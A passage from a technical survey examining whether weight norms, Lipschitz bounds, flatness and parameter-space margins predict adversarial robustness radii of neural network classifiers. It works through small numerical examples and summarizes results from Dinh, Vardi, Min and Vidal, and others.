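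Multiplying all the weights by the same factor, by contrast, changes the scores. In a bias-free ReLU network with 50 layers, a factor of 1.1 multiplies every score, the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant by 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117, but no decision or radius changes. Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019), in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, use this to argue that controlling the Lipschitz bound alone gives no assurance about generalization. The same objection applies to robustness, and knowing the exact Lipschitz constant would not answer it without also knowing the scores.

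### Rescaling also changes flatness

Much of the interest in flatness comes from the hypothesis that networks at flat minima of the loss make fewer errors on new data. Dinh and colleagues dispute this hypothesis. Their main tool is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. At a minimum, its largest eigenvalue measures how steeply the loss curves upwards in the sharpest direction.

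The single-unit network also illustrates this problem. Suppose it has one training example, with input 1 and target 1, and the loss is (vw − 1)². Every positive pair with vw = 1 fits the example perfectly and computes the same function. The Hessian at such a pair has 2v² and 2w² on its diagonal and 2 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 0 and 2(v² + w²). The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which one weight increases and the other decreases so that the output stays the same. The larger eigenvalue is 4 at w = v = 1 and 200.02 at w = 10, v = 0.1.

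For a network with one hidden layer, write the loss as L(θ₁, θ₂), with one argument for each layer's weights. Rescaling leaves it unchanged:

L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(αθ₁, θ₂/α).

Differentiating both sides twice shows that, at the rescaled setting, second derivatives within the first layer shrink by a factor of α² and those within the second grow by the same factor. By choosing α, Dinh and colleagues can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue as large as they like at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. In deeper networks, they can raise many eigenvalues at once, so counting sharp directions does not solve the problem either.

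Other definitions of flatness have the same problem. One measure of sharpness is the largest rise in the loss within a distance ε in parameter space, divided by one plus the loss at the minimum. At w = 10, v = 0.1, a step of length 0.1 reaches v = 0, where the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 1. At w = v = 1, no step of that length raises the loss by more than about 0.02. Another measure of flatness is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its value there. For ReLU networks, that volume is infinite at every minimum where no layer is zero, so all of these minima are equally flat by this definition.

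In the single-unit example, rescaling can increase the largest eigenvalue without limit but can't bring it below 4, since v² + w² is at least 2vw. Weight normalization removes this lower limit. It writes a weight vector as w = s·u/‖u‖, where s is a scale and u is a vector whose length can change without changing the network. Every minimum therefore has equivalents that are arbitrarily sharp in u and others that are arbitrarily flat. Dinh and colleagues expect batch normalization to behave similarly. For ordinary ReLU networks, they found no rescaling argument against sharpness measured within a randomly chosen subspace, but this measure also fails under weight normalization.

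Their argument concerns test error, but it also applies directly to robustness, because equivalent settings have the same radius at every input. It is still influential, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) treats it as a critical limitation of the flat-minima hypothesis. The argument establishes that lopsided settings exist, but training may rarely end at one. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that among minima found by standard algorithms, those that generalize well have tended to be flatter. Flatness and robustness may therefore still be correlated among networks trained in similar ways. Even so, the argument shows that robustness cannot be inferred from a flatness value without also knowing how the network's weights are scaled.

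Dinh and colleagues also considered measuring how sensitive the function is to its input, but pointed out that the measured sensitivity depends on how the input is represented. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every gradient is 255 times smaller. The robustness radius also depends on the representation, but stating the distance metric and the units removes the ambiguity.

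### One norm, many functions

The opposite problem is that different functions can have the same norms. For example, two linear networks with two layers each can share the first layer diag(2, ½) and have the same output weights in a different order, (2, ½) in the first network and (½, 2) in the second. The first network computes 2 × 2x₁ + ½ × ½x₂ = 4x₁ + ¼x₂, and the second computes x₁ + x₂. Each network classifies an input by the sign of its output, and distances are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

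| Quantity | Output weights (2, ½) | Output weights (½, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Spectral norms of the layers | 2 and 2.06 | 2 and 2.06 |
| Product bound | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| True Lipschitz constant | 4.01 | 1.41 |
| Radius at (0.1, 1) | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Radius at (0.25, 1) | 0.31 | 0.88 |

Swapping the output weights changes the function because the hidden units stay in place. The network with output weights (2, ½) amplifies x₁ in both layers. In the other network, the second layer cancels the scaling applied by the first.

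At (0.1, 1) the scores are 0.65 and 1.1, which accounts for part of the difference between the radii. At (0.25, 1) both scores are 1.25, so the two networks have the same norm in every layer and the same output margin, but one radius is still 2.8 times the other. The guaranteed radius at this input is 1.25/4.12 ≈ 0.30 for both networks. It is valid for both, but it is almost exact for one and only about a third of the true radius for the other.

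Sanyal and colleagues observed something similar in a realistic network. They trained ResNet110, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 with two methods that impose the same product bound. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Their own method also lowers the stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, to 30% of its original value. Their method produced a network that was much less sensitive to random noise and had a test accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 71.5% for spectral normalization. This is evidence that the product bound misses something about behaviour near the data, but not evidence about the robustness radius, because average sensitivity to random noise can be low even if a harmful perturbation lies nearby. The stable rank is also a weight-space measure, but adding it to the product bound would not distinguish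 the pair of linear networks, because their corresponding layers have the same stable rank.

### Why the product bound overshoots

In small examples the product bound is only a few times too large, but the error can grow quickly with depth. This error has three sources.

One reason the product of the layers' spectral norms can far exceed a network's true Lipschitz constant is that the leading singular vectors of successive layers may be misaligned, meaning that the direction a layer stretches most is not the direction the next layer stretches most. Consider 20 layers that alternate between diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2), with a ReLU after each. Every spectral norm is 2, so the product bound is 2²⁰, or about a million. But each pair of layers doubles and then halves the first coordinate, and halves and then doubles the second, so positive inputs come out unchanged and the true Lipschitz constant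 is 1.

The product bound also doesn't depend on the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) explains that the bound holds for any activation function that doesn't increase distances. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, has two layers of norm √2 and hence a product bound of 2. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1, because only one of the ReLUs is active at a time. Replacing both ReLUs with the absolute value function makes the same weights compute 2|x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 2, so a bound that holds for both activation functions can't be lower than 2.

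The remaining source of slack is that the global Lipschitz constant covers the worst case over all inputs, including those far from any data. For example, suppose a classifier decides by the sign of f(x) = x + 100·ReLU(x − 1000). At x = 1, the score is 1 and the decision boundary is at x = 0, so the true radius is 1. But the slope is 101 for inputs above 1,000, so the global constant is 101 and the guaranteed radius is less than 0.01. A tighter estimate of the global constant can reduce the slack from misalignment and inactive ReLUs, but it can't help here because 101 is already the exact value.

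### How large the gap is in trained networks

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the gap by bounding the true Lipschitz constant from above and below. The upper bound is the product bound. For the lower bound, they computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the input, at many data points. Its spectral norm at each point is the network's local Lipschitz constant there, and the true global constant is at least the largest of these values.

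The first experiment used a toy problem that could be checked almost exhaustively. The inputs were points in a 10-by-10 square, in three classes with overlapping distributions, and a ReLU network was trained until it classified every training point correctly. The training points gave a lower bound of 135.8, within 6% of the 144.2 obtained by sampling a million points across the whole square. The product bound was 389.1, or 2.7 times the dense estimate. The largest Jacobians were near the decision boundary, which ran close to the training data, and this explains why checking only the training points gave nearly the same maximum.

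The gap is much larger in deep networks. For ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, the lower and upper bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude on a sample of 200,000 ImageNet images. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training, which requires an average factor of only 3.5 per layer. A guaranteed radius calculated from such a bound is effectively zero, whatever the output margin.

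The lower bound could in principle be the misleading one, if the network has very steep regions that the sampled images miss. Khromov and Singh looked for such regions in ResNet18, a smaller network of the same family. They took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and evaluated a million weighted averages of them. The norms shifted upwards, but by less than a factor of two. The product bound is therefore unlikely to describe the network near the data. Steeper regions could still exist, because averaging images doesn't search for the worst case, and a sampled lower bound can't certify a radius.

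A loose bound might still be useful for comparing networks if it were equally loose for all of them, but Khromov and Singh's results give reason to doubt that it is. They tracked both bounds while training two networks, with hidden-layer widths of 256 and 65,536, on a small dataset, MNIST1D. In the narrower network, training multiplied the lower bound by 63 and the upper bound by 66. In the wider one, it multiplied the lower bound by 40 but the upper bound by only 10. The product bound therefore tracked the growth in measured sensitivity closely in the narrower network but understated it fourfold in the wider one.

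Larger Jacobians don't necessarily mean less robustness. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, can keep falling as a network inflates scores that are already correct, which raises the output margins along with the Lipschitz constant. But Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with mean squared error, which penalises scores that overshoot their targets, so score inflation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

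### How far newer bounds narrow the gap

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is intractable for large networks, so researchers have looked for tighter bounds. LipSDP, a method from 2019, uses limits on the activation function's slope that the product bound ignores. It solves a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices, which requires steeply more computation as the network grows. Syed and Hu show that the product bound corresponds to one particular solution of the LipSDP conditions, generally not the best one. Closed-form methods find better solutions without running the full optimisation.

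Recent improvements among these methods are modest. Syed and Hu compared several new formulas with ECLipsE-Fast, the leading closed-form method at the time. For a three-layer network with 100 neurons per layer trained on MNIST, their best formula lowered the bound by 8%, from 18.79 to 17.32. For a randomly generated network with 100 layers, the bound fell by 9%, from 74.57 to 67.64. The best formula varies with the network, and the one that did best on the deep random networks gave a higher bound than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four MNIST networks. All of these bounds are global, so they still include the worst case over inputs far from the one being studied.

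Restricting the calculation to a ball around one input gives much larger gains. Like Huang and colleagues, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, start from the range of values that can reach each neuron. They use this range to limit the slope of the neuron's activation function, and these limits may be much narrower than those that hold for all inputs. The narrower limits give a tighter bound for the next layer, and the method repeats this through to the output. This gives a proven upper bound for the whole ball, with computation that grows only linearly with depth.

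The paper's most dramatic example is a randomly generated 30-layer network whose product bound is 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The gradient norm at the centre of the ball is 0.0015, about 13 orders of magnitude lower. As the radius of the ball shrinks from 5 to 1/3125, the local bounds fall by many orders of magnitude and approach the gradient norm. The steepest drop comes at a radius of about 1/25 for the tightest variant and 1/125 for a faster one. In a 40-layer random network, the local bound was more than ten million times tighter than a version of LipSDP that splits the network into blocks of ten layers and multiplies the results. However, random networks can be extremely flat around a particular point, so these figures are probably a poor guide to trained networks.

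The improvement is smaller on trained networks but still useful. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on MNIST, one normally and one with a Jacobian penalty. For the penalised network, whose product bound is 236.4, local bounds increased the average guaranteed radius 6.14-fold. Its local bounds, averaged over 20 sampled inputs, were also smaller than the other network's, and it failed less often under an ℓ2 PGD attack at every distance tested, from 1/256 to 1/2. The local bounds varied more between inputs as the ball shrank, which is expected if sensitivity differs between neighbourhoods.

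Neither paper closes the gap in a network like ResNet50. Both tested fully connected networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work. Their results nevertheless indicate that much of the information missing from weight measures is in the input and the size of the ball around it. A local bound uses both of these as well as the weights, so it is not a weight-space measure. It describes the function's behaviour in one neighbourhood, and that behaviour also determines the robustness radius.

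### Measures that ignore rescaling

Defenders of weight-space measures have a good reply to the rescaling argument. If a measure changes under a transformation that leaves the function alone, one can replace it with a version that doesn't. Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, do this for flatness. They consider every way of rescaling the layers by positive factors whose product is 1, and take the smallest trace of the Hessian among the resulting settings. (The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and also of the eigenvalues.) For a network with D layers and no biases, the minimum has a simple formula:

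minimum sharpness = D × (T₁ × T₂ × … × T_D)^(1/D),

where T_d is the trace of the part of the Hessian that belongs to layer d. In the single-unit example, the two traces are 2v² and 2w². Since vw = 1, the formula gives 2 × √(4v²w²) = 4 at every scaling, including the one where the ordinary trace is 200.02.

Weight decay does something similar for norms during training. Among the pairs with vw = 1, the penalty w² + v² is smallest at w = v = 1, so weight decay pushes unbalanced layers towards balance. The parameter-space margin removes the freedom to scale the whole network. Rescaling hidden units does not change the path norm. Together, these remedies answer much of the objection that one function has many norms.

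Scale-invariant sharpness measures do not answer the objection that different functions can have the same norm. Under squared loss, the two linear networks above both exactly fit a single training example with input (0.25, 1) and target 1.25. Both have hidden values (0.5, 0.5) and output weights of the same length, so they also have the same Hessian trace for each layer, 9.03 for the first and 1 for the second. Minimum sharpness is therefore 2 × √9.03 ≈ 6.01 for both. The networks have the same training loss, layer norms, output margin and scale-invariant sharpness, yet their robustness radii at the training input are 0.31 and 0.88.

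The path norm does separate this pair, with values of 4.25 and 2, but it fails to separate others. One network might compute 4x₁ along a single path. Another might compute x₂ along one path and add 1.5x₁ and −1.5x₁, which cancel, along two more. Both networks have a path norm of 4, and both scores at (0.25, 1) are 1, but the radii there are 0.25 and 1.

Ibayashi and colleagues tested their measure on MNIST with 0% to 100% of the labels shuffled. It correlated with the gap between training and test accuracy about as well as an earlier scale-invariant measure did. They did not test whether it also correlates with robustness to input changes.

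Removing the rescaling freedom will probably not be enough, because a scale-invariant measure still compresses the remaining degrees of freedom into a single number. A bias-free network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden ReLU units and 10 outputs has 101,632 weights. Rescaling offers one free factor per hidden unit, so fixing all 128 factors leaves 101,504 degrees of freedom.

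## Whether a large margin in parameter space keeps inputs far from the decision boundary

Multiplying all of a network's weights by the same factor changes their norm but not the parameter-space margin, so the margin avoids one of the objections to plain weight norms. Gradient-based training also tends to move a network towards a large parameter-space margin even without a penalty on the weights, which researchers call an implicit bias. In a linear classifier, this bias moves the decision boundary as far as possible from the training inputs. If the same were true of networks with hidden layers, ordinary training would tend to make them robust, and a small norm at a given output margin would be evidence of robustness.

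### What gradient flow converges to

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. Lyu and Li, followed by Ji and Telgarsky, proved where it leads when a homogeneous network with two classes learns under the exponential loss e^(−q) or the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−q)), where q is the output margin. Suppose the loss at some point falls low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training input correctly. From then on the loss tends to zero, the norm ‖θ‖ grows without limit, and the direction θ/‖θ‖ converges. The limiting direction is that of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

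minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input xᵢ,

where the label yᵢ is 1 or −1. A KKT point is a parameter setting that satisfies these constraints and the first-order conditions for a minimum:

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), with λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 unless yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1.

The gradient here is with respect to the parameters. The condition means that the parameters are a weighted sum of gradients from the training inputs with the smallest output margin.

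The exponential shape of the loss explains why training ends up there. Each input's contribution to the gradient is weighted in proportion to e^(−q), where q is its output margin. If two inputs have margins of 10 and 12, the first gets e² ≈ 7 times the weight of the second. Once the parameters have grown enough to double both margins, the ratio is e⁴ ≈ 55. Eventually only the inputs with the smallest margins have a noticeable effect, and the parameter vector aligns with a combination of their gradients.

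For a linear classifier, the condition becomes w = Σ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, and *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (*Provable Unlearning*, 2025) notes that every KKT point is then a global optimum. In a non-linear network, a KKT point may not be a global optimum, so gradient flow favours a large parameter-space margin but doesn't necessarily find the largest one. After a finite time, it also satisfies the conditions only approximately.

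### A robust network that training does not find

Vardi and colleagues used this theorem to show that a preference for large parameter-space margins can make a network fragile. They consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

and m training inputs of length √d in d dimensions. The inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is small compared with d. Inputs drawn at random from a high-dimensional sphere have this property. Any two of them are about √(2d) apart, so there is plenty of room for a decision boundary between the classes.

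A robust network for such data is easy to construct with one hidden unit per training input. For exactly orthogonal inputs, the construction sets wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d, bⱼ = −1 and vⱼ = yⱼ. At input xⱼ, unit j receives 2 − 1 = 1 and every other unit receives −1, so only unit j is active and the output is yⱼ. The negative biases keep the other units off throughout a large neighbourhood of xⱼ. Vardi and colleagues prove that changing the decision at any training input requires an ℓ2 perturbation longer than √d/4. A version with adjusted weights and biases works for inputs that are only roughly orthogonal.

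Their main theorem shows that gradient flow converges to a different kind of network. If the training set is small enough and each class makes up at least a fixed share of it, then for every KKT point there is one vector

z = η Σ yᵢ xᵢ, with η > 0 and a length of order √(d/m),

that flips every training input. Subtracting z from any positive input lowers the output from 1 to −1 or less, and adding it to any negative input raises the output from −1 to 1 or more. The direction of z depends only on the training data. The theorem holds for any number of hidden units and any starting point from which training reaches a low enough loss. It therefore reproduces two familiar experimental observations in a simple setting: a single perturbation can fool a network on many inputs, and perturbations made for one network often fool another.

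### Three hundred inputs in 900 dimensions

The table compares four networks to illustrate how far norm and robustness can diverge. The training set has 300 exactly orthogonal inputs of length 30 in 900 dimensions, with 150 in each class, so inputs from opposite classes are 42.4 apart. All four networks have an output margin of exactly 1 at every training input. The figures are illustrative calculations, not results from the paper.

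| Network | Squared weight norm | Lowest squared norm after rescaling units | ℓ2 robustness radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per input, biases of −1 | 601.3 | 601.3 | at least 15 |
| One unit per input, no biases | 300.3 | 20.0 | 2.44 |
| Two units that compute w·x | 2.67 | 2.31 | 1.73 |
| Two units at a KKT point | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.73 |

The top row is the robust construction. Each unit contributes 4/900 for its incoming weights, 1 for its bias and 1 for its output weight, so 300 units give 601.3. Each unit's incoming weight vector has length 1/15, so a perturbation shorter than 15 changes the unit's input by less than 1. This is too little to switch off the active unit or switch on any other, so the decision can't change. The general theorem guarantees a radius of only 7.5.

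The network without biases uses wⱼ = xⱼ/900 instead. Every training input now lies exactly at the activation threshold of the other 299 units. An attacker can shrink a positive input slightly and add a small multiple of each of the 150 negative inputs, which activates 150 opposing units at once. A step of length 30/√151 ≈ 2.44 reaches the decision boundary.

The third network has no dedicated units. It computes ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x), which equals w·x, with w = Σ yᵢxᵢ/900. The output at each training input is its label, and the length of w is √(300/900) ≈ 0.577, so the radius is 1/0.577 ≈ 1.73. A step of this length moves the input by only 0.1 along each of the 300 training directions, but together these small movements bring the output to 0. A step twice as long changes the output at any training input from 1 to −1 or the reverse.

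The two-unit linear network does not satisfy the KKT conditions, but a similar network does. Its positive unit points along the sum of the positive inputs minus one-seventh of the sum of the negative inputs and has a bias of about 0.2. The negative unit mirrors it. Each unit's pre-activation is exactly zero at the inputs of the opposite class. Compared with the linear network, this network has a lower squared norm, 1.53, and the same radius, 1.73.

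From the top of the table to the bottom, the parameter-space margin rises from 0.0017 to 0.65, while the radius falls to at most about a ninth of its value in the top row. Unbalanced weights can't explain this, because the order of the norms stays the same after rescaling each unit to minimize its network's norm. The robust network needs a large norm because it has 300 separate units with sizeable biases, which also make it robust.

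### Why every KKT point is fragile

The KKT conditions also apply to each unit's weights and bias separately:

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if input i activates unit j, 0 if it doesn't, and somewhere from 0 to 1 if the unit's input is exactly zero. The robust construction violates the bias condition. Each of its units is active at only one training input and has an output weight that matches that input's label, so the formula for bⱼ can't give a negative number. The construction requires −1.

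In the general proof, a positive training input moves against the direction Σ yᵢxᵢ. (The argument for negative inputs is symmetrical.) Vardi and colleagues first show that each training input has an output margin of exactly 1, so the output has to fall by 2 to reach −1. If a unit has a positive output weight, its weight vector combines positive inputs with positive coefficients and negative inputs with negative coefficients. The vector therefore points broadly along Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the move can't increase the unit's contribution. Near-orthogonality prevents the cross terms between different inputs from reversing the sign.

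Units with negative output weights point the opposite way, so the move increases their inputs. The formulas for wⱼ and bⱼ limit how far below zero a unit's input can be at a training point, so these units cannot be as far from switching on as those in the robust construction, where the increase might have no effect. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two training inputs, a step with coefficient η₁ = (p + 1)/(d − mp) brings all of their inputs to at least zero. In the 300-point example, that step is only 0.58 long. Any further movement in the same direction increases these units' outputs and lowers the network's score. The network must also classify the negative training inputs correctly, which gives these units a minimum total strength and so bounds the length of the remaining step.

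### How far the result extends

The theorem requires m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). For exactly orthogonal inputs in 900 dimensions, this allows 300 of them. Random inputs have inner products of up to about √d log d, so the permitted number of inputs grows only like √d/log d, and the perturbation is of order d^(1/4) up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary training sets are well above these limits. Vardi and colleagues extend the theorem to larger sets in which only the inputs that attain the smallest output margin need to satisfy the condition, but one can't tell before training which inputs those will be.

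They therefore tested larger training sets experimentally. They drew inputs at random from a sphere in d dimensions, with d between 100 and 1,000, and assigned them random labels. They then trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on between d^0.5 and d^1.5 examples (up to about 31,600 at d = 1,000). In every case, a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all the inputs whose output margins were within 10% of the smallest. These inputs made up at least 92% of each training set. With d training examples, varying the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference to how long the perturbation had to be.

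This is good evidence that the size limit comes from the proof rather than the phenomenon, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary training. The labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them, and training continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, with a learning rate that kept increasing to make this possible. The theorem and the experiments also cover robustness only at the training inputs.

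*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to test inputs. The data come from k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster means have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. Each input is a cluster mean plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate. The training set must have at least k ln²(d) examples and can have many more than d.

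For sufficiently large d, they prove that with high probability every KKT point classifies new inputs accurately, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the predicted class of almost all of them. The perturbation is along Σ y⁽ʲ⁾μ⁽ʲ⁾, the sum of the cluster means weighted by their labels. The same KKT conditions therefore imply both high test accuracy and small radii. A different network, with one unit per cluster, suits the task equally well and has radii above √d/8 at almost all inputs.

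The explanation starts with the linear classifier that adds up all the cluster directions. This classifier is sensitive to movement along all of these directions, whereas the robust network is sensitive to only one of them near each input. The ReLU networks at KKT points are not linear, but they are also sensitive to all k directions. If k is small, the perturbation size √(d/k) is comparable to the distance between clusters, so this vulnerability to small perturbations disappears.

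The theorem's conditions are demanding. With exactly orthogonal means and σ = 1, they require at least about 50 million dimensions for ten clusters. With much tighter clusters, σ = 1/√d, about 3,400 dimensions are enough. These conditions are sufficient for the proof but probably far from necessary.

The KKT conditions describe the limit of infinitely long training, but the fragility doesn't depend on training for an unrealistically long time, at least in the setting that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Feature Averaging*. They study gradient descent after a finite number of steps, assuming exactly orthogonal cluster centres, fixed output weights and small initial weights. Each hidden unit's weight vector comes to resemble an almost equally weighted average of cluster centres, and the network is not robust to perturbations of order √(d/k), although robustness at order √d is possible.

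### Changing the activation function or the labels

The same preference for a large margin need not lead to fragility if the network has a different activation function. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace ReLU(w·x) with

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. With a larger p, the output for an input of length 1 is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by (cos θ)^(p − 1), where θ is the angle between the input and w. Units therefore respond much less to inputs that point in a different direction from w. The network is still homogeneous.

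Raising the ReLU to a power p matters because the attack on ReLU networks relies on many small contributions. Moving an input 0.1 towards another cluster adds 0.1 to a ReLU unit's output, but only 0.001 with p = 3 (for w of length 1). For example, a network can have one unit for each of 300 orthogonal inputs of length 1 in two equal classes, with wⱼ = xⱼ, vⱼ = yⱼ and no biases. The squared norm of its weights is 600 and every output margin is 1, for every p. The robustness radius is 1/√151 ≈ 0.08 with p = 1, but 0.71, half the distance between two inputs, with p = 2 or 3. The same weights give radii that differ almost ninefold depending on p, so no measure computed from the weights alone could predict the difference.

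Min and Vidal analyse two specific classifiers for K clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1. A ReLU classifier whose units point along the average direction of each class has a critical radius of about 1/√K. A classifier with p ≥ 2 and units that point at individual clusters has a critical radius of about √2/2. For ten clusters, the two radii are about 0.32 and 0.71. Both classifiers are accurate on unperturbed inputs when the noise is small.

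Their robustness theorem covers these two classifiers but doesn't show that training finds them. They conjectured that gradient flow from small initial weights finds the averaging classifier for p = 1 and the cluster-by-cluster classifier for p of 3 or somewhat more. (If p is too large, the units hardly respond to any input and training stalls.) In support of the conjecture, a partial analysis showed that early in training, when the weights are small and mainly change direction, a ReLU unit already close to its class average stays there, while units with p ≥ 3 move away from that average. In experiments with 1,000 dimensions and ten clusters, the trained networks were close to the predicted classifiers, and the network with p = 3 was much more robust to an ℓ2 PGD attack than the one with p = 1.

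Later proofs cover much of the conjecture. Li and colleagues confirmed the ReLU part in their setting. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) reports that Min and Vidal themselves proved in 2025 that gradient flow with the modified activation finds robust solutions on clustered data. The reply to the earlier negative results therefore applies to networks trained by gradient flow as well as to networks built by hand.

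The improvement may not depend on clusters. When Min and Vidal trained networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits, robustness to an ℓ∞ attack increased with p, and accuracy on clean images did not suffer. If each digit were a cluster, the theory would suggest that the units learn individual digits, but they did not. Min and Vidal suspect that the larger variety of hidden features explains the gain. They saw a similar improvement when they used features from a pre-trained network to sort photographs of 256 kinds of object into ten artificial classes.

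Li and colleagues get a similar effect by changing the labels and keeping ReLU. They train a network to identify the cluster each input comes from, then map the predicted cluster to one of the two original classes. They prove that the resulting classifier has robustness of order √d, the best possible order. Labeling each cluster forces the network to learn the clusters separately, whereas with only two labels it can average the clusters within a class, which is a simpler solution. Li and colleagues also report that finer labels improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even with standard training.

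### When a smaller norm does help

All the harmful perturbations so far are combinations of training inputs or cluster centres. Perturbations in directions that the training data never use behave differently. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study data that lie in a linear subspace of the input space, and train only the first layer of a two-layer network. The gradient for each unit's weights is a combination of training inputs, so it lies in the subspace. The component of the weights orthogonal to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training.

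Those leftover weights make the network unnecessarily sensitive. If a is the share of hidden units active at an input and r is the share of dimensions outside the data subspace, then under standard initialization the output's gradient in the unused directions very likely has a length of at least √(ar/2). This is 0.49 when half the units are active and the data lie in 32 of 784 dimensions. A large gradient alone does not prove that a nearby input has a different decision. Melamed and colleagues prove separately that such an input exists, but only for sufficiently narrow networks. With 752 unused dimensions, their proof allows at most three hidden units, which they regard as a limitation of the proof technique.

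An ℓ2 penalty on the weights removes the leftover part, because nothing in the data opposes the penalty there. Each training step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. After T steps, the gradient in the unused directions is very likely at most

(1 − ηλ)^T √(2ar).

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, about 3,700 steps reduce the leftover weights to a fortieth of their original size. Starting from smaller weights has the same effect. The regression model described earlier, in which one input coordinate is always zero, is a simple example of this.

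Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network, using artificial data and MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. With smaller initial weights, PGD attacks needed larger perturbations when they could use any direction or only directions the data doesn't use. The smaller weights had almost no effect when the attacks had to stay inside the data subspace. Small initial weights therefore don't make a network robust in general. The averaging that Li and colleagues prove also occurs in networks that start from small weights.

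Real images fit the assumption only approximately. In MNIST, 95% of the variance lies in 153 of the 784 dimensions, and in CIFAR-10 it lies in 216 of the 3,072. The remaining dimensions still carry some signal, so training adjusts the corresponding weights too, though probably less than the others.

### Which assumptions decide the direction of the effect

The positive and negative results are compatible because they concern different directions in input space. At a KKT point, every hidden unit's weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so it has no component in any direction orthogonal to all of them. A small norm helps in such directions because sensitivity to them adds to the norm without improving any output margin. Within the span of the data, a small norm favours units shared by many inputs, whereas robustness may require separate units with large biases, which increase the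 norm. Whether reducing the norm increases the radius at a given input therefore depends largely on which kind of direction leads to the nearest decision boundary.

Inside the span, the number of separate groups in each class also matters. Smorodinsky and colleagues study the smallest case, with training inputs at −1 and 1 on a line and two ReLU units with trainable weights and biases. With only one input per class, averaging within a class does not reduce the radius. The only KKT direction puts the boundary at 0, which gives both inputs the optimal radius of 1. Maximizing the parameter-space margin therefore also maximizes the robustness radius, as it does in a linear model.

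Even when training converges to the optimal radius, it can do so slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that for almost every starting point with a low enough loss, the gap between the radius and its optimum shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t steps of gradient descent. This is because the boundary's distance from 0 is the difference between the two biases divided by a sum of weight sizes. The difference settles at a constant that depends on the initial weights, while the sum grows only logarithmically. If the biases start at zero and the weights have the correct signs but unequal sizes, the network begins with an optimal boundary, moves away from it and then slowly returns.

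The slow rate does less practical harm in this example than one might expect. With starting weights of 2.5 and −0.5, zero biases and a step size of 0.05, the update rules bring the boundary to about 0.08 from its best position after a million steps, so the smaller of the two radii is already 0.92. Getting within 0.01 would take an impractically large number of steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, but they prove the rate only for this network.

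The results on KKT points above also assume a particular optimizer, because the norm in the margin problem depends on the optimizer. They are for gradient flow and the ℓ2 norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) defines the margin problem and its KKT conditions for a general norm on the parameters. With a different norm, the formulas for each unit's weights and bias change, and the proofs of fragility would have to be redone. So neither the negative theorems nor the favourable result for two inputs automatically applies to a network trained with Adam.

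Depth may matter too. All the theorems on robustness and fragility in this section concern networks with one hidden layer, and most assume orthogonal or nearly orthogonal data. They refute the general claim that a larger parameter-space margin implies a larger input margin, but they don't show that the relationship is negative in deep image classifiers.

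## Whether norms and margins track robustness across trained networks

The theorems on parameter-space margins do not establish whether norms and margins track robustness in deep image classifiers. One can test this by training many networks, computing a weight-space measure for each, and checking whether the measure ranks them by robustness. Jiang and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2019 for ordinary generalization rather than robustness, using small custom-built networks trained without adversarial attacks. They noted that a measure may work only when one particular training choice varies, so they also compared networks that differed in a single choice.

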